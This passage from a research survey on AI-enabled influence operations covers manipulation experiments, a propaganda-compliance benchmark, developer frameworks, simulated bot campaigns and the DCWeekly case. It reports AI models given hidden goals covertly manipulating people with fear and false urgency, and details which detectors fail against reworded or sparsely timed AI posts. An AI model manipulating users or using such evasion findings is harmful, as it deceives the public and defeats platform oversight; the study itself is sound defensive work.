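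Behaviour changed less than opinion. On public policy, 34% of the people who read the cards agreed to sign a petition for the promoted position, compared with 39% and 40% in the two groups that talked to the AI. Donations did not differ measurably. In the investment experiment, 52% of card readers staked some of a small bonus on their chosen strategy, compared with 60% and 62% in the AI groups. The AI had no detectable effect on whether people gave up part of their bonus for a trial of a supplement.

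The researchers also used another model to look for eight manipulative techniques in the policy conversations, including appeals to fear and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies from the AI told to manipulate and 8.8% of replies from the AI that had only a hidden goal. Yet the two AIs were about equally effective on policy, so the extra manipulation seems to have added little. On supplements, however, the share of people who switched rose from 41% to 55% when the AI was explicitly told to manipulate.

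People's views changed less when the AI appealed to fear or guilt, and more when it maligned other groups or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. These are only correlations. The AI may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting, which would make fear look less effective than it was.

The 8.8% figure is some evidence that a model can manipulate people without being told to. But the researchers had still given this AI a covert goal, so it was not acting entirely on its own initiative.

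When the researchers replaced participants with simulated users, the model used manipulative techniques in 64.5% and 22.3% of its replies, more than twice as often as with real people. Testing only with simulated users would therefore have overstated how often the model manipulates people.

Indian participants also responded differently from British or American ones in 22 of 24 statistical comparisons. On policy and health, they were more likely to take the promoted action even though the conversations strengthened their existing views less. Most of the persuasion experiments described earlier used British or American participants, so their results may not apply to a crisis elsewhere.

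Participants in Akbulut and colleagues' study knew they were talking to an AI. The study did not examine fake accounts, groups, voice calls or the use of a model to write campaign material. Its results apply most directly to operations that hold private conversations, and less to those that publish posts.

### How often models agree to write propaganda

*InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would write such posts. Its system collects about a million articles and posts a week from outlets and accounts linked to Russia, China and Iran. It extracts claims that would be harmful if people believed them, discards those that a fact-checking model rates as true, and samples 50 a week. The researchers then ask each model, in four different ways, to write material supporting each claim. None of the requests mentions disinformation or where the claim came from.

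A second model classifies each reply by whether it strengthens the claim, repeats it, weakens it or leaves it out. Its labels for whether a reply promoted the claim matched human judgements 92% of the time. Quelle and colleagues count a model as complying only if its reply repeats or strengthens the claim.

Compliance rates ranged from 9% for Claude Haiku 4.5, from the American company Anthropic, to 91% for Ministral 14B, an open model from the French company Mistral. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol complied in 44.5% of cases but never made a claim worse. Mistral's Ministral models strengthened the claim in more than 60% of their replies, and one added an accusation about turning deadly pathogens into weapons.

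The most compliant models were open, but openness alone does not explain the difference. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that also releases open models, had a compliance rate higher than Anthropic's but lower than Mistral's. Size does not explain the difference either, as Mistral's smallest and largest models all complied more than 87% of the time. Newer models are not always more cautious. Claude Opus 5 complied in 13% of cases, compared with about 3% for its predecessor.

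Openness matters more for what an operator can do after a model refuses a request. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) warns that releasing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, may let people remove its safeguards. But an operator has little need to remove a cautious model's safeguards when another model complies nine times in ten.

A low compliance rate can partly reflect censorship or a general reluctance to write about politics, rather than recognition of propaganda. Quelle and colleagues also asked for posts about harmless political claims, and many of the safer models refused those too. When asked for posts about well-supported claims critical of China, all but one of the Chinese models had compliance rates 55 to 78 percentage points lower than for comparable harmless claims.

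A much less political test produced very different results. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) asked ten models to write posts supporting 540 false claims about things that do not exist. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 2.4% of the requests, Claude Opus 5 refused 0.6%, and the other eight models refused none.

The two tests count different things. In *InfoOps Bench*, Claude Opus 5 wrote a post in 56% of cases, but most of those posts weakened the claim or left it out. The other test counted only explicit refusals. The subject probably matters too, because a claim that serves a hostile state calls for more caution than an invented object does.

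In an emergency, a dangerous falsehood can look like ordinary local news. A false report that a bridge has closed, for example, contains no slur or conspiracy theory. The models tested in *InfoOps Bench* had no web access, so they could not have checked whether a bridge had closed an hour earlier. Even with web access, a model might find nothing during an information void. Refusal rates for established propaganda are therefore weak evidence of how often models would help with a new rumour.

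### Whether a refusal lasts

*InfoOps Bench* tests one request at a time, whereas an agent running a campaign would take many steps. Suppose a model refuses 5% of single requests. If each step of a 50-step task carries an independent 5% chance of refusal, the model has only an 8% chance of finishing without one:

0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08

But if the model judges the whole task only once, at the start, it will finish 95% of the time. The refusal rate for single requests is the same in both cases, so it cannot show how well safeguards would hold over a long campaign.

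Either result is plausible. Many steps, such as summarising the latest police statement or answering a resident politely, look harmless on their own, but a long record of the task may reveal a purpose that no single request would. Quelle and colleagues mention AgentHarm, a set of tests that checks for refusals in tasks with several steps, but it covers harmful requests in general rather than influence operations.

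Akbulut and colleagues' experiments offer limited evidence on false pretences. Gemini pursued its hidden goal through at least five exchanges with each participant. The models Jones and Bergen tested posed as humans for five minutes. Neither study required a model to maintain a false identity for weeks.

### How developers and regulators treat the risk

AI companies disagree about whether to test for these abilities before releasing a model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) removed persuasion from the dangerous capabilities that the company tracks most closely. To be tracked, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm must be immediate or impossible to reverse. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said persuasion did not fit these criteria and that many of its risks needed solutions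 across society. The company continued to ban political campaigning with its products and to investigate influence operations that used them.

Experts disagreed about the change. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that offers tools against manipulated media, told Fortune (2025) that it struck him as "a mistake" given how persuasive models were becoming. An AI safety researcher who spoke anonymously thought it was reasonable to deal with malicious persuasion through the terms of service, and said the risk was hard to evaluate before release.

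In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its safety framework. The April 2026 version sets a warning level for models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, to a degree that could cause severe harm. Google calls this level exploratory. The definition covers people's interactions with the model itself, so it fits a deceptive chatbot better than a model that writes posts for others to publish.

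Google nevertheless shares some of OpenAI's reasoning. It recommends only moderate security for models that reach this level, because it expects the harm to develop relatively slowly and society to be able to defend itself. This reasoning is plausible for a campaign to change opinion over several months, but less convincing for a false evacuation order, which can do harm before anyone corrects it.

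Other developers also test for this risk. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses harmful manipulation, among other capabilities, and Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) at Shanghai AI Laboratory include persuasion and manipulation in their assessment of frontier risks.

European rules have brought the subject back into OpenAI's published policies. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary and helps developers comply with the AI Act. According to Akbulut and colleagues, both the Act and the Code define harmful manipulation mainly by its results. The Act bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities only when they cause significant harm or are likely to. Akbulut and colleagues prefer to count attempts as well, because developers can observe a model's behaviour before release but not its consequences.

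OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to meet the Code and a Californian law, lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, including influence operations and election interference. Its threshold for severe harm, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, is also lower than the thousands of deaths in the earlier framework, so an emergency hoax could more easily reach it. However, OpenAI sets capability levels for cyberattacks but not for manipulation, and says monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

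The new document did not replace the *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI still describes as its foundation for managing the most serious risks. OpenAI was preparing another version in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

OpenAI's preference for monitoring has some merit. Tests before release measure what a model can do under conditions researchers choose. An operator's success also depends on having credible accounts, reaching people and avoiding removal by platforms. None of the tests described here covers those steps, but monitoring can reveal real attempts at them. However, monitoring misses anyone who runs an open model privately, and a record of what a model wrote does not show whether anyone believed it.

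## Simulated campaigns and expert crisis scenarios

An AI influence operation needs a capable model, accounts, a platform and an audience. Researchers can study these together only in simulations, because releasing a swarm of hostile AI agents on the public during an emergency would be unethical. In simulations, AI agents coordinate with little direction, and detectors struggle to find them when they post rarely. Researchers can learn much less from simulations about whether a campaign would change real people's minds, because their assumptions largely determine how easily the simulated people are persuaded. Experts have also written crisis scenarios, which can help identify weak points but not estimate how likely a crisis is.

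### How researchers simulate a campaign

The University of Zurich's secret experiment on Reddit drew strong criticism even though it took place on a debating forum in normal times. A similar experiment after an explosion could send people towards danger. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025) describes field experiments in emergencies as practically and ethically impossible. Observations of real emergencies are also scarce and hard to generalise from.

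Older simulations gave each artificial person a few fixed rules, such as sharing a post once three friends have shared it. In newer ones, a language model decides what each person writes and shares. They usually have six parts:

- a persona, which describes the person the model should play;
- a memory of what that agent has seen and done;
- a network that records who follows whom;
- a feed, which selects the posts each agent sees;
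- operator agents, which pursue the campaign's goal;
- an outcome measure, such as use of a hashtag or a change in a simulated attitude.

In each round, agents read their feeds and choose whether to post, reply, share or do nothing. The software then updates the feeds, so one agent's post can affect what others do next.

### How well AI agents coordinate

In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) used the open model Llama 3.3 70B to simulate 50 users of a network modelled on X. Ten were operators who promoted a political candidate and a hashtag that only they knew at the start. The other 40 were ordinary users whose profiles came from real Twitter accounts. Half of these 40 shared the campaign's politics and half opposed them.

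The researchers compared three conditions and ran each three times, for 50 rounds. In the first, operators knew only their goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third, they reviewed their results every five rounds and proposed strategies, which another agent combined into a ranked plan.

| Measure | Goal only | Teammates known | Joint planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators' re-shares that boosted other operators | 82% | 96% | 94% |
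| Possible links between operators that formed | 74% | 89% | 89% |
| Overlap in what operators re-shared (0 to 1) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Original posts that carried the hashtag | 42% | 47% | 54% |
| Re-shares by ordinary users per operator post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |

Orlando and colleagues conclude that knowing one's teammates produces nearly as much coordination as joint planning. That is true of the first two measures, but ten operators can form only 90 links, and they formed 80 of them (89%) when they just knew their teammates, so planning could add little. On the other three measures, knowing teammates produced only about half the gain that planning did.

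Operators often cooperated even when they weren't told who was on their side. Each could re-share posts from 49 accounts, of which 9 (18%) were other operators, yet those accounts received 82% of operators' re-shares. The hashtag probably helped operators recognize one another, since at first only they used it.

The researchers call this coordination emergent, meaning the agents developed it themselves, and write that the agents received no explicit guidelines for coordinating. However, in their appendix they describe the second condition's instructions as adding "explicit instructions for coordination", so some of the improvement may come from agents following those instructions.

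An operator would still learn from this experiment that a group of agents may not need a detailed plan or a human commander. But the agents did not disguise themselves well. They did not develop on their own the varied voices that theorists expect of a swarm. On a similarity scale where identical posts score 1, their posts scored about 0.9 and ordinary users' posts about 0.6.

The experiment provides little evidence about impact. Every run included operators, so there was no comparison with a network without them. Planning brought more re-shares from ordinary users but not a more varied audience. As Orlando and colleagues acknowledge, a user can repeat a hashtag to argue against it.

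### Measuring a change in simulated opinion

In *IO Factory*, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) simulated 10,000 civilians and 1,000 operators. A hidden manager agent guided the operators through the stages of a campaign, from studying the audience to adapting the message. The researchers ran each campaign 13 times and added the missing comparison by pairing every run with one that had the same civilians but no operators.

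One campaign promoted both trust in Russia and support for eating insects. On a scale from 0 to 10, each attitude rose by 0.13 points more than in the comparison runs. A second campaign lowered trust in public institutions by 0.34 points. All three effects were statistically significant.

Their size depends heavily on a formula that the researchers chose. When a civilian sees a relevant post, a language model rates how persuasive it is, which way it points and how confident the rating is. The software then multiplies several numbers:

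change in attitude = direction × persuasiveness × confidence × trust in the source × civilian's weight × repetition × update rate

If a post has a persuasiveness of 0.5, a confidence of 0.8 and a source trust of 0.4, an update rate of 0.1 moves the civilian's attitude by 0.016 points when the remaining factors are set to 1. Doubling the rate doubles the movement to 0.032. The simulation doesn't show which rate is right for real people, so statistical significance means only that the result would probably recur under the same assumptions.

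The formula also has no term for forgetting, although most of AI's effect on real people's opinions faded within months. Olejnik and colleagues say their results do not estimate real-world persuasion. They offer the system as a way to make assumptions explicit and to trace each simulated change to the posts that caused it.

Used that way, it can separate changes in opinion from the amount of discussion, which observers of real platforms often confuse. Trust in Russia and support for eating insects rose by the same amount, but about 2.9% of the civilians' own posts concerned Russia and only 1.0% concerned insects. An analyst who judged the campaign by how much people talked about each subject would have thought the Russian message far more successful.

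In Capture the Narrative, an Australian student contest organised by researchers at the University of New South Wales, 108 teams from 18 universities built AI bots to support one of two candidates in a fictional presidential election. Open Forum's *Capturing the narrative* (2026), an article by three of the organisers, reports that the bots wrote more than 7 million posts in four weeks, or about 2,300 per team per day. These made up over 60% of all content on the contest's social media platform. Simulated voters narrowly elected the left-leaning candidate, Victor. When the organisers reran the election without the bots, his opponent Marina won, with a swing of 1.78%.

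The organisers conclude that the bots changed the result, but the article describes only one election with bots and one without. Simulated voters may not behave identically twice, so separating the bots' effect from chance would require many repeated runs, as in *IO Factory*. The teams also worked for both candidates, so 1.78% is at most a net effect, and each side could have moved many votes that the other cancelled out.

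The contest is better evidence about production. Students who started from simple tutorials and used cheap consumer AI could flood a platform. They also learned to seek reactions. One finalist said they "needed to get a bit more toxic to get engagement", which fits the worry that a swarm might learn to provoke replies without learning to persuade.

### Checking a simulation against a real war

In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested whether a simulated public behaves like a real one by comparing it with a crisis that had not been used to build it. They collected 1.07 million messages posted between March and August 2025 in 195 public channels on Telegram, a messaging service. A fifth of the messages concerned the conflicts in Gaza and between Israel and Iran. Telegram channels broadcast to subscribers and forward one another's messages, so each simulated agent represented a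 channel rather than a person.

The researchers built 100 agents using only messages from March to May, then simulated June to August, a period that included the June war between Israel and Iran. The agents learned of the war from the real posts of 20 official and state-media channels, which the software replayed. Nobody instructed the agents to post more because of the war.

The agents' daily number of posts about the conflict rose and fell much as it had in reality, with a correlation of 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect match. A simple statistical model that posted more whenever official channels did reached 0.64. The agents also kept roughly the same channels at the centre of the forwarding network.

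However, the simulated channels missed most of the initial surge. On the first day of the war, the real channels posted 10.6 times as much about the conflict as on a typical day the week before, while the simulated ones posted only 2.2 times as much. The agents talked about the conflict too much in calmer times, which left less room for a surge. Over the three months, it took up 52% of their messages, compared with 27% for the real channels. Showing the model a more representative sample of each channel's past posts raised the first-day surge to 3.0 times the usual level, still far below that of the real channels.

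The agents also chose to forward the same messages too often. Among forwarded messages, 3.2% passed through four or more simulated channels, compared with 1.1% in reality. A rumour might therefore spread too widely in such a simulation, even though the agents underreact when a war begins, and correcting one error would not correct the other.

### Detecting coordinated agents

Antonakaki and Ioannidis also tested whether software could find a coordinated campaign. On a real platform, nobody knows for certain which accounts belong to a campaign, so investigators cannot count those they miss. The researchers therefore inserted 5, 10 or 20 artificial channels into their copy of the Telegram data, without posting anything online. An AI model wrote the channels' messages. Most were ordinary comments on the news, and a few promoted a fictional claim, such as a rumour that a humanitarian corridor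 would open.

Five detectors then ranked every channel by how coordinated it seemed with the others. The table shows the chance that a detector ranked a random campaign channel above a random real one. Guessing would again score 50%.

| What the detector looks for | Where it worked | Where it struggled |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Copied posts: 100% | Reworded posts: 36–53% |
| The same link within an hour | Posts with a shared link: 100% | Posts without one: no better than guessing |
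| Posting at the same moment | Posts within five minutes: 95–97% | Posts spread over hours: 42–54% |
| Similar words | Claims with distinctive names: 86–93% | Vague claims: 74–80% |
| Similar meaning, even across languages | Four campaign posts per channel a day: 100% | One vague post a day: 87–94% |

The first three methods look for repetition, which language models make unnecessary, so investigators who rely on these methods will miss many AI campaigns. Comparing meaning works much better, and it detected campaigns that mixed English and Russian as easily as those in one language.

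It still struggled with quiet campaigns, and a score of 87% or 94% makes its performance look better than it was. Campaign channels ranked above most real channels but below the real ones that most resembled each other, so an analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one campaign channel.

Lowering the threshold would have caught more of them, but with many false alarms. To catch eight channels out of ten in the harder of the two quiet campaigns, the detector wrongly flagged 16.6% of the 195 real channels, or about 32. It wrongly flagged 29% of the channels that gather open-source intelligence and 27% of those aligned with Iran, but 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones. Channels that relay the same sources look coordinated even when they act independently.

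The results only partly support the theory that a crisis helps a swarm to hide. During the first two weeks of the war, the accuracy of the detector that looks for similar words fell to 81%, and it wrongly flagged five of just eight Israeli channels. The method that compares meaning still found every campaign that posted four times a day.

When the researchers put campaigns inside the simulation instead of the real data, every detector failed. Even the one that compared the meaning of posts scored only 57% to 61%. The main reason was that one model wrote for all the simulated channels, though the campaign channels also had more ordinary posts to hide among. By the detector's measure, innocent channels in the simulation were about 40 times as coordinated as real ones. Antonakaki and Ioannidis warn that real platforms could move in this direction as more people use AI to write their posts.

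In the simulation, the detector also flagged many ordinary channels that the campaign had persuaded, a problem that better detectors might not solve. When ordinary simulated channels could see the campaign's posts, 10 to 15 of them restated its claims in their own words within a week, but none did when they could not see the posts. A platform that removed every account repeating a false claim in similar terms could therefore punish people for believing it.

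### What a simulated audience can show

*TeleTwin* is the only one of these simulations that its makers tested against a later real crisis. The test covered what channels posted but not what people believed, because the simulation contains no subscribers. A model can reproduce the daily volume of conversation about a war and still be wrong about how many people change their minds.

The choice of model could also alter the results. Orlando's agents all ran on Llama, and those in *TeleTwin* ran on a version of Qwen, a Chinese open model. Olejnik and colleagues used Google's Gemma for their main results. In preliminary runs with Qwen and a third family of models, their system still worked, but the campaigns' messages could vary in specificity. Models also differ widely in how readily they write propaganda, so a simulated campaign's success might depend on which model plays the operators. Using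 a different model to play the public might also make that simulated public more gullible.

None of these studies tested whether simulated people are easier to sway than real ones. They may be, because the software makes agents read posts that a person might scroll past, and language models often agree with what they have just read. Google DeepMind's model tried to manipulate simulated users more often than real people, so a simulated audience can at least change how the persuader behaves. But simulated people may also underreact to a rumour about a school or a bank, because they have no child at the school or savings in the bank.

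Researchers could test this by giving simulated people the same messages that real people saw in earlier experiments. If a message moved real opinions by 6 points and simulated opinions by 12, the simulation would be twice as sensitive as it should be. Correcting the simulation for opinions about tax might not correct it for a rumour about a poisoned water supply.

*IO Factory* compares AI operators with no operators, which measures their simulated impact but not AI uplift. To estimate uplift, it would also need runs in which operators worked at the speed and cost of people, or repeated fixed messages as older bots do. None of the studies includes such a comparison.

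Simulations can help emergency planners even when they don't predict events. Li and colleagues worked with a university's emergency team for more than a year to simulate a graduation ceremony, eventually using 13,000 agents that moved through the crowd and talked to one another. The team used the results to improve volunteer training, evacuation procedures and infrastructure planning. The team came to trust the simulation only after it could check parts of it against reality, which is much easier for a crowd leaving a stadium than for a hostile campaign.

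### A bank run, step by step

Expert scenarios rely on people's judgement instead of software. In September 2025 the think tank Demos and CETaS, the security centre that studied Channel3Now, brought together 30 experts from industry, academia and government. Seger describes the four crises they developed. In the first, deepfakes are used to blame a minority for a chemical attack carried out by the far right. In the second, corrupted digital records undermine the courts. In the third, a foreign technology power uses its control of digital services to cripple essential ones. The fourth, a bank run, shows most clearly how false information could lead to harm.

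It has five steps. The table adds to Seger's account a judgement of how much each step needs AI and what might interrupt it.

| Step | Precedent | Need for AI | What might interrupt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile states exaggerate real weaknesses in British banks over a long period | Persistent foreign operations against the UK | None, though AI makes it cheaper | Trusted local news; media literacy |
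| Small but real thefts from accounts come to light and look like a cover-up | Breaches are plausible, but Seger names no such case | None, though AI may help the thieves | Cybersecurity; prompt disclosure |
| Panic spreads through social media, private messages and deepfakes of trusted financial figures | Metro Bank in 2019; deepfake investment scams | Only for the deepfakes | Platform crisis protocols; signed official statements |
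| Withdrawals overwhelm banking apps | Past IT failures | None | More capacity; backup systems |
| One bank needs emergency support, which seems to confirm the collapse | None given | None | Government plans and clear information about guaranteed deposits |

Metro Bank is the best precedent for the third step. The bank had a real problem, an accounting error it discovered in January 2019, and its shares had fallen 70% by May, according to Which?'s *Metro Bank share price plummets* (2019). A WhatsApp message then urged anyone with an account or safe deposit box there to empty it, saying the bank was in financial difficulty. As the rumour grew, people soon heard that the bank would not open on Monday and that they would lose anything left in their boxes, according to Euromoney's *WhatsApp pours fuel on Metro Bank's PR fire*.

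The Week's *Metro Bank* reported that hundreds of people went to branches that weekend and that the bank's shares fell by more than 7% early on Monday. The bank had 1.7 million customers, so fewer than one in a thousand of them queued. The episode shows that a short false message with some truth behind it can make people withdraw money, but it is much weaker evidence that such a message can bring down a bank, let alone a national banking system.

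The rumour did not need AI either. It reached people through friends and relatives, and Business Insider noted how hard it is to counter a falsehood inside private, encrypted chats. A deepfake of a well-known financial adviser might persuade people who would ignore an anonymous message. Seger cites a fake video of Martin Lewis, a British consumer champion, that led one person to put £76,000 into a fund that did not exist. But that person expected to make money, and nobody has shown that a similar video would start a run.

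The fourth step has become easier since 2019 because people can move money from their phones. Technology sped up the run on Silicon Valley Bank in the United States, according to the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Modern finance is efficient. It's also remarkably vulnerable*. Most accounts there held more than the $250,000 that deposit insurance covered, so their owners had good reason to withdraw their money. Customers whose savings are fully guaranteed have less reason to do so, if they know about the guarantee and trust it.

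In one study, the campaign group Say No to Disinfo and the firm Fenimore Harper showed AI-generated rumours about banks to 500 people in the UK. Tech Monitor reports that 33.6% said they were extremely likely to move their money and 27.2% somewhat likely. According to Cyprus Mail's *AI generated content raises risks of more bank runs, UK study shows* (2025), the researchers calculated that £10 spent on adverts could shift up to £1 million in deposits.

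That calculation is hard to believe. It uses survey answers to predict what people would do with their savings, and assumes that an advert in a crowded feed gets as much attention as a rumour in a survey. Tech Monitor gives the projection as at least 405 people for every 1,000 adverts, whereas Chen and colleagues' advert for a chatbot drew fewer than one in 100 viewers into a conversation. Neither news report gives a figure for the same rumour written by a person, so we cannot tell from the survey results how much of the effect came from AI.

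### Where intervention could break the chain

A detailed scenario can seem more likely than it is, because each step sounds reasonable once the previous one has happened. Suppose each of the five steps has an 80% chance of following from those before it. The chance that all five happen is:

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

If each step has a 50% chance, the whole sequence has only a 3% chance. Halving the chance of any one step also halves the chance of the whole sequence, which helps the defender. But a real bank run could happen another way. The Metro Bank rumour spread without a long foreign campaign or thefts from accounts, so preventing those would not have stopped it.

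The experts found seven areas for intervention that mattered in all four scenarios:

- local and regional news;
- media and information literacy;
- provenance of content and data;
- cybersecurity and digital infrastructure;
- management of risks from AI;
- crisis protocols for online platforms;
- preparedness in government and among regulators.

Most of these measures would be useful even if AI added nothing to the threat. A bank whose app keeps working can show customers that their money is still there, whoever started the rumour. Provenance is more specific to AI and would help most if the Bank of England and other institutions routinely signed their statements before any crisis. Platform protocols would do less about private messages, which platforms cannot easily read. A separate CETaS study, which included a simulated security incident, recommended thresholds for government to use in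 deciding when AI-driven falsehoods require escalation, according to Think Digital Partners' *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation* (2026).

Seger writes that the seven areas promise to be the most efficient targets. The workshops could identify where experts expected an intervention to help, but efficiency also depends on how much the intervention costs and how much harm it prevents. Reviving local newspapers could take decades, whereas a bank could write its emergency messages in a week. Mapping both onto the same diagram does not show which is the better use of money.

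### Whether earlier scenarios were predictive

Seger defends the method by writing that similar exercises anticipated communication failures during the COVID-19 pandemic and events resembling the Southport riots. The earlier exercise informed *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies*, which Seger and colleagues published in October 2020, months after the pandemic had begun. But the newsletter distillations/constellations, in *dinner parties and information ecosystems* (2026), dates the scenario work to 2018 and describes one scenario as involving a global pandemic, with speculation about its origin, widespread disinformation and a heavier burden on health services.

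If that date is right, the experts described several features of the pandemic before it happened. They deserve some credit, particularly for seeing that confusion about the facts would make a health emergency worse. But epidemiologists had warned of a pandemic for years, and rumours had accompanied earlier epidemics. A report from 2018 would be stronger evidence than one completed after the pandemic began.

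A fair test must also count the scenarios that did not come true. CSER's *Tackling misinformation during crisis*, from the Cambridge research centre that helped to run the exercise, lists six of them:

| Scenario | What happened later |
|---|---|
| Global health crisis | COVID-19, a clear match |
| Character assassination | Common, but also common before 2018 |
| State fake news campaign | Common, but also common before 2018 |
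| Economic collapse | The UK had a severe recession in 2020, but no collapse that false information caused |
| Xenophobic ethnic cleansing | Southport resembles it only in the hostility towards a minority |
| "Epistemic babble", in which people can no longer tell truth from fiction | Partial at most; people struggle with many fakes but still recognise some |

One clear match in six is a modest record, but not a failure. The list gives no probabilities or deadlines, so readers can't tell how surprising any of the results are. The scenarios are also so broad that later events will often resemble one of them. Southport could count as a match for the scenario about ethnic cleansing, but only if a week of riots counts as a milder version of it.

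Seger argues that the bank run has not happened because the right factors have not yet combined. That may be true, but the same could be said of a crisis that will never happen. The experts could make the four 2025 scenarios testable by giving each a probability and a date, and stating in advance which events would count as a match.

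## Influence operations caught using AI

Influence operations already use AI, and some have left enough evidence to study. In the best-documented case, a website linked to Russia published 2.4 times as many articles a day after it began using AI. But the operations that spread furthest used AI mostly for supporting work, and they spread because journalists or politicians picked up their claims. No investigation of these cases has shown that AI helped an operation persuade more people.

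### The 2016 baseline

To judge what AI adds, researchers need to know what operations achieved without it. The best evidence comes from Russia's Twitter campaign before the 2016 US presidential election. The Internet Research Agency, an organisation closely linked to the Russian government, ran accounts that posed as Americans. For *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users several times during the campaign and collected the posts that could have appeared in each person's feed.

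An estimated 32 million Americans could have seen at least one Russian post in the eight months before the election, but 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and 10% for 98%. In the last month, the average feed contained about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents, so the campaign mainly reached people who already favoured Donald Trump.

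Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's opinions, perceptions of how far apart the candidates were, or votes. They estimated that exposure lowered Trump's vote among these users by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from a 1.15-point fall to a 0.78-point rise. About a fifth of American adults used Twitter, so even a 0.78-point rise among them would have added less than 0.2 points to his national vote.

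Schroeder and colleagues describe this as no detectable effect on "opinions or turnout", but Eady's team did not test turnout separately. One of their measures grouped people who did not vote with those who switched candidate or voted for a third party.

The study was observational, covered only Twitter, and could not show which posts people read. Its estimates depend heavily on the few partisans who had most of the exposure, so a campaign that reached undecided people might have had a larger effect. Eady and colleagues suggest that the operation may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked, which damaged trust in the election.

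### Ranking operations by their spread

Investigators rarely have surveys linked to people's feeds, so they usually measure how far an operation's claims spread. *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020) proposes six categories for comparing operations using only what outsiders can observe.

| Category | How far the operation spread |
|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform |
| 2 | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
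| 3 | Several communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Beyond social media, into mainstream news media |
| 5 | Celebrities, politicians or other prominent people repeat or respond to it |
| 6 | It prompts a policy response or a call for violence |

Suppose someone invents a story about a poisoned reservoir. If only one Facebook group discusses it, the operation is in Category 1. If a newspaper reports the story as fact, the operation moves to Category 4, and if a member of parliament then demands an inquiry, it reaches Category 5.

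Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* (2020) presents the scale as a way to measure impact without measuring changes in people's behaviour. The lower categories measure reach, since a story can cross five platforms without anyone believing it. Category 6 comes closer to measuring impact, although investigators would still have to show that the operation caused the response.

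*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits operations that seek to go viral but has limits for those that do not seek wide exposure. For example, a false call to an emergency control room could send ambulances to the wrong town and still be rated Category 1.

### DCWeekly before and after AI

DCWeekly.org posed as an American news site and used fictional journalists. In December 2023 the BBC and researchers at Clemson University revealed that it belonged to a Russian influence operation. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) analysed 22,889 of its articles from April to November 2023, having collected almost everything the site had published before the exposure.

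Until 20 September, DCWeekly copied its articles from a few other sites, mainly the far-right site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT, with minor edits. After that date, it used an OpenAI model to rewrite articles, mostly from Fox News and Russian state media. The operators carelessly published some of the model's notes to them, which revealed the instructions they had given it. According to one note, the article favoured Republicans and portrayed Democrats negatively. Other notes scored stories by importance, so the operators probably also used AI to help choose articles.

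Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. The site had slowed in the two months before the change, so Wack and colleagues made a cautious comparison with the busier period before that. They could not rule out that something else changed in September, such as the number of staff.

AI gave the site far more material to choose from, because it could rewrite an ordinary Fox News report with the slant the operators wanted and translate Russian articles into English. A site that only copies articles is limited to what like-minded outlets publish. Faster writing is unlikely to explain much of the increase, since copying an article takes almost no time.

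The evidence on the range of topics is weaker than Wack and colleagues suggest. They used software to estimate how much of each article was about each of 28 topics. They then calculated each article's entropy, which is zero when an article covers only one topic and rises as its content is spread across more topics. Average entropy rose from 0.29 to 0.45, an increase of about 55%, but they describe the new figure as "almost twice" the earlier one.

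The average entropy of individual articles measures how much each article mixed topics, not how many topics the site covered. A site with 28 articles on 28 different topics would score zero if each article kept to its own topic. A second analysis gives better evidence of change. Another model rated how far articles mentioned certain subjects, and the average rating rose from 0.29 to 0.69 for guns and from 0.61 to 0.83 for crime. Both increases remained after the researchers controlled for mentions of Israel and Ukraine, so the war that began in Israel and Gaza that October does not explain them. The site changed its mix of subjects, but the operators may not have planned the change.

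Wack and colleagues showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the site began using AI and ten published after. Both sets substantially raised agreement with the articles' main claims. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference could be due to chance, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. This resembles Goldstein's finding that GPT-3 wrote propaganda almost as persuasive as the original. Professional partisan writers had produced the older articles, so matching them was an achievement, though it gave the operators no persuasive advantage.

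The survey could not show what effect the site had on the public. Most of the site's articles were meant to make it look like a real newspaper, so that people would trust the false stories the operators planted among them. The operators published more than a dozen such stories there, including one that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media users repeated the yacht story. Members of the US Congress did too, which would put it in Category 5. AI may have helped by making the site look busier and more varied. To measure that help, researchers would need to know how far the same story would have spread from the older version of the site, which used copied articles.

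### Russian and Iranian fronts

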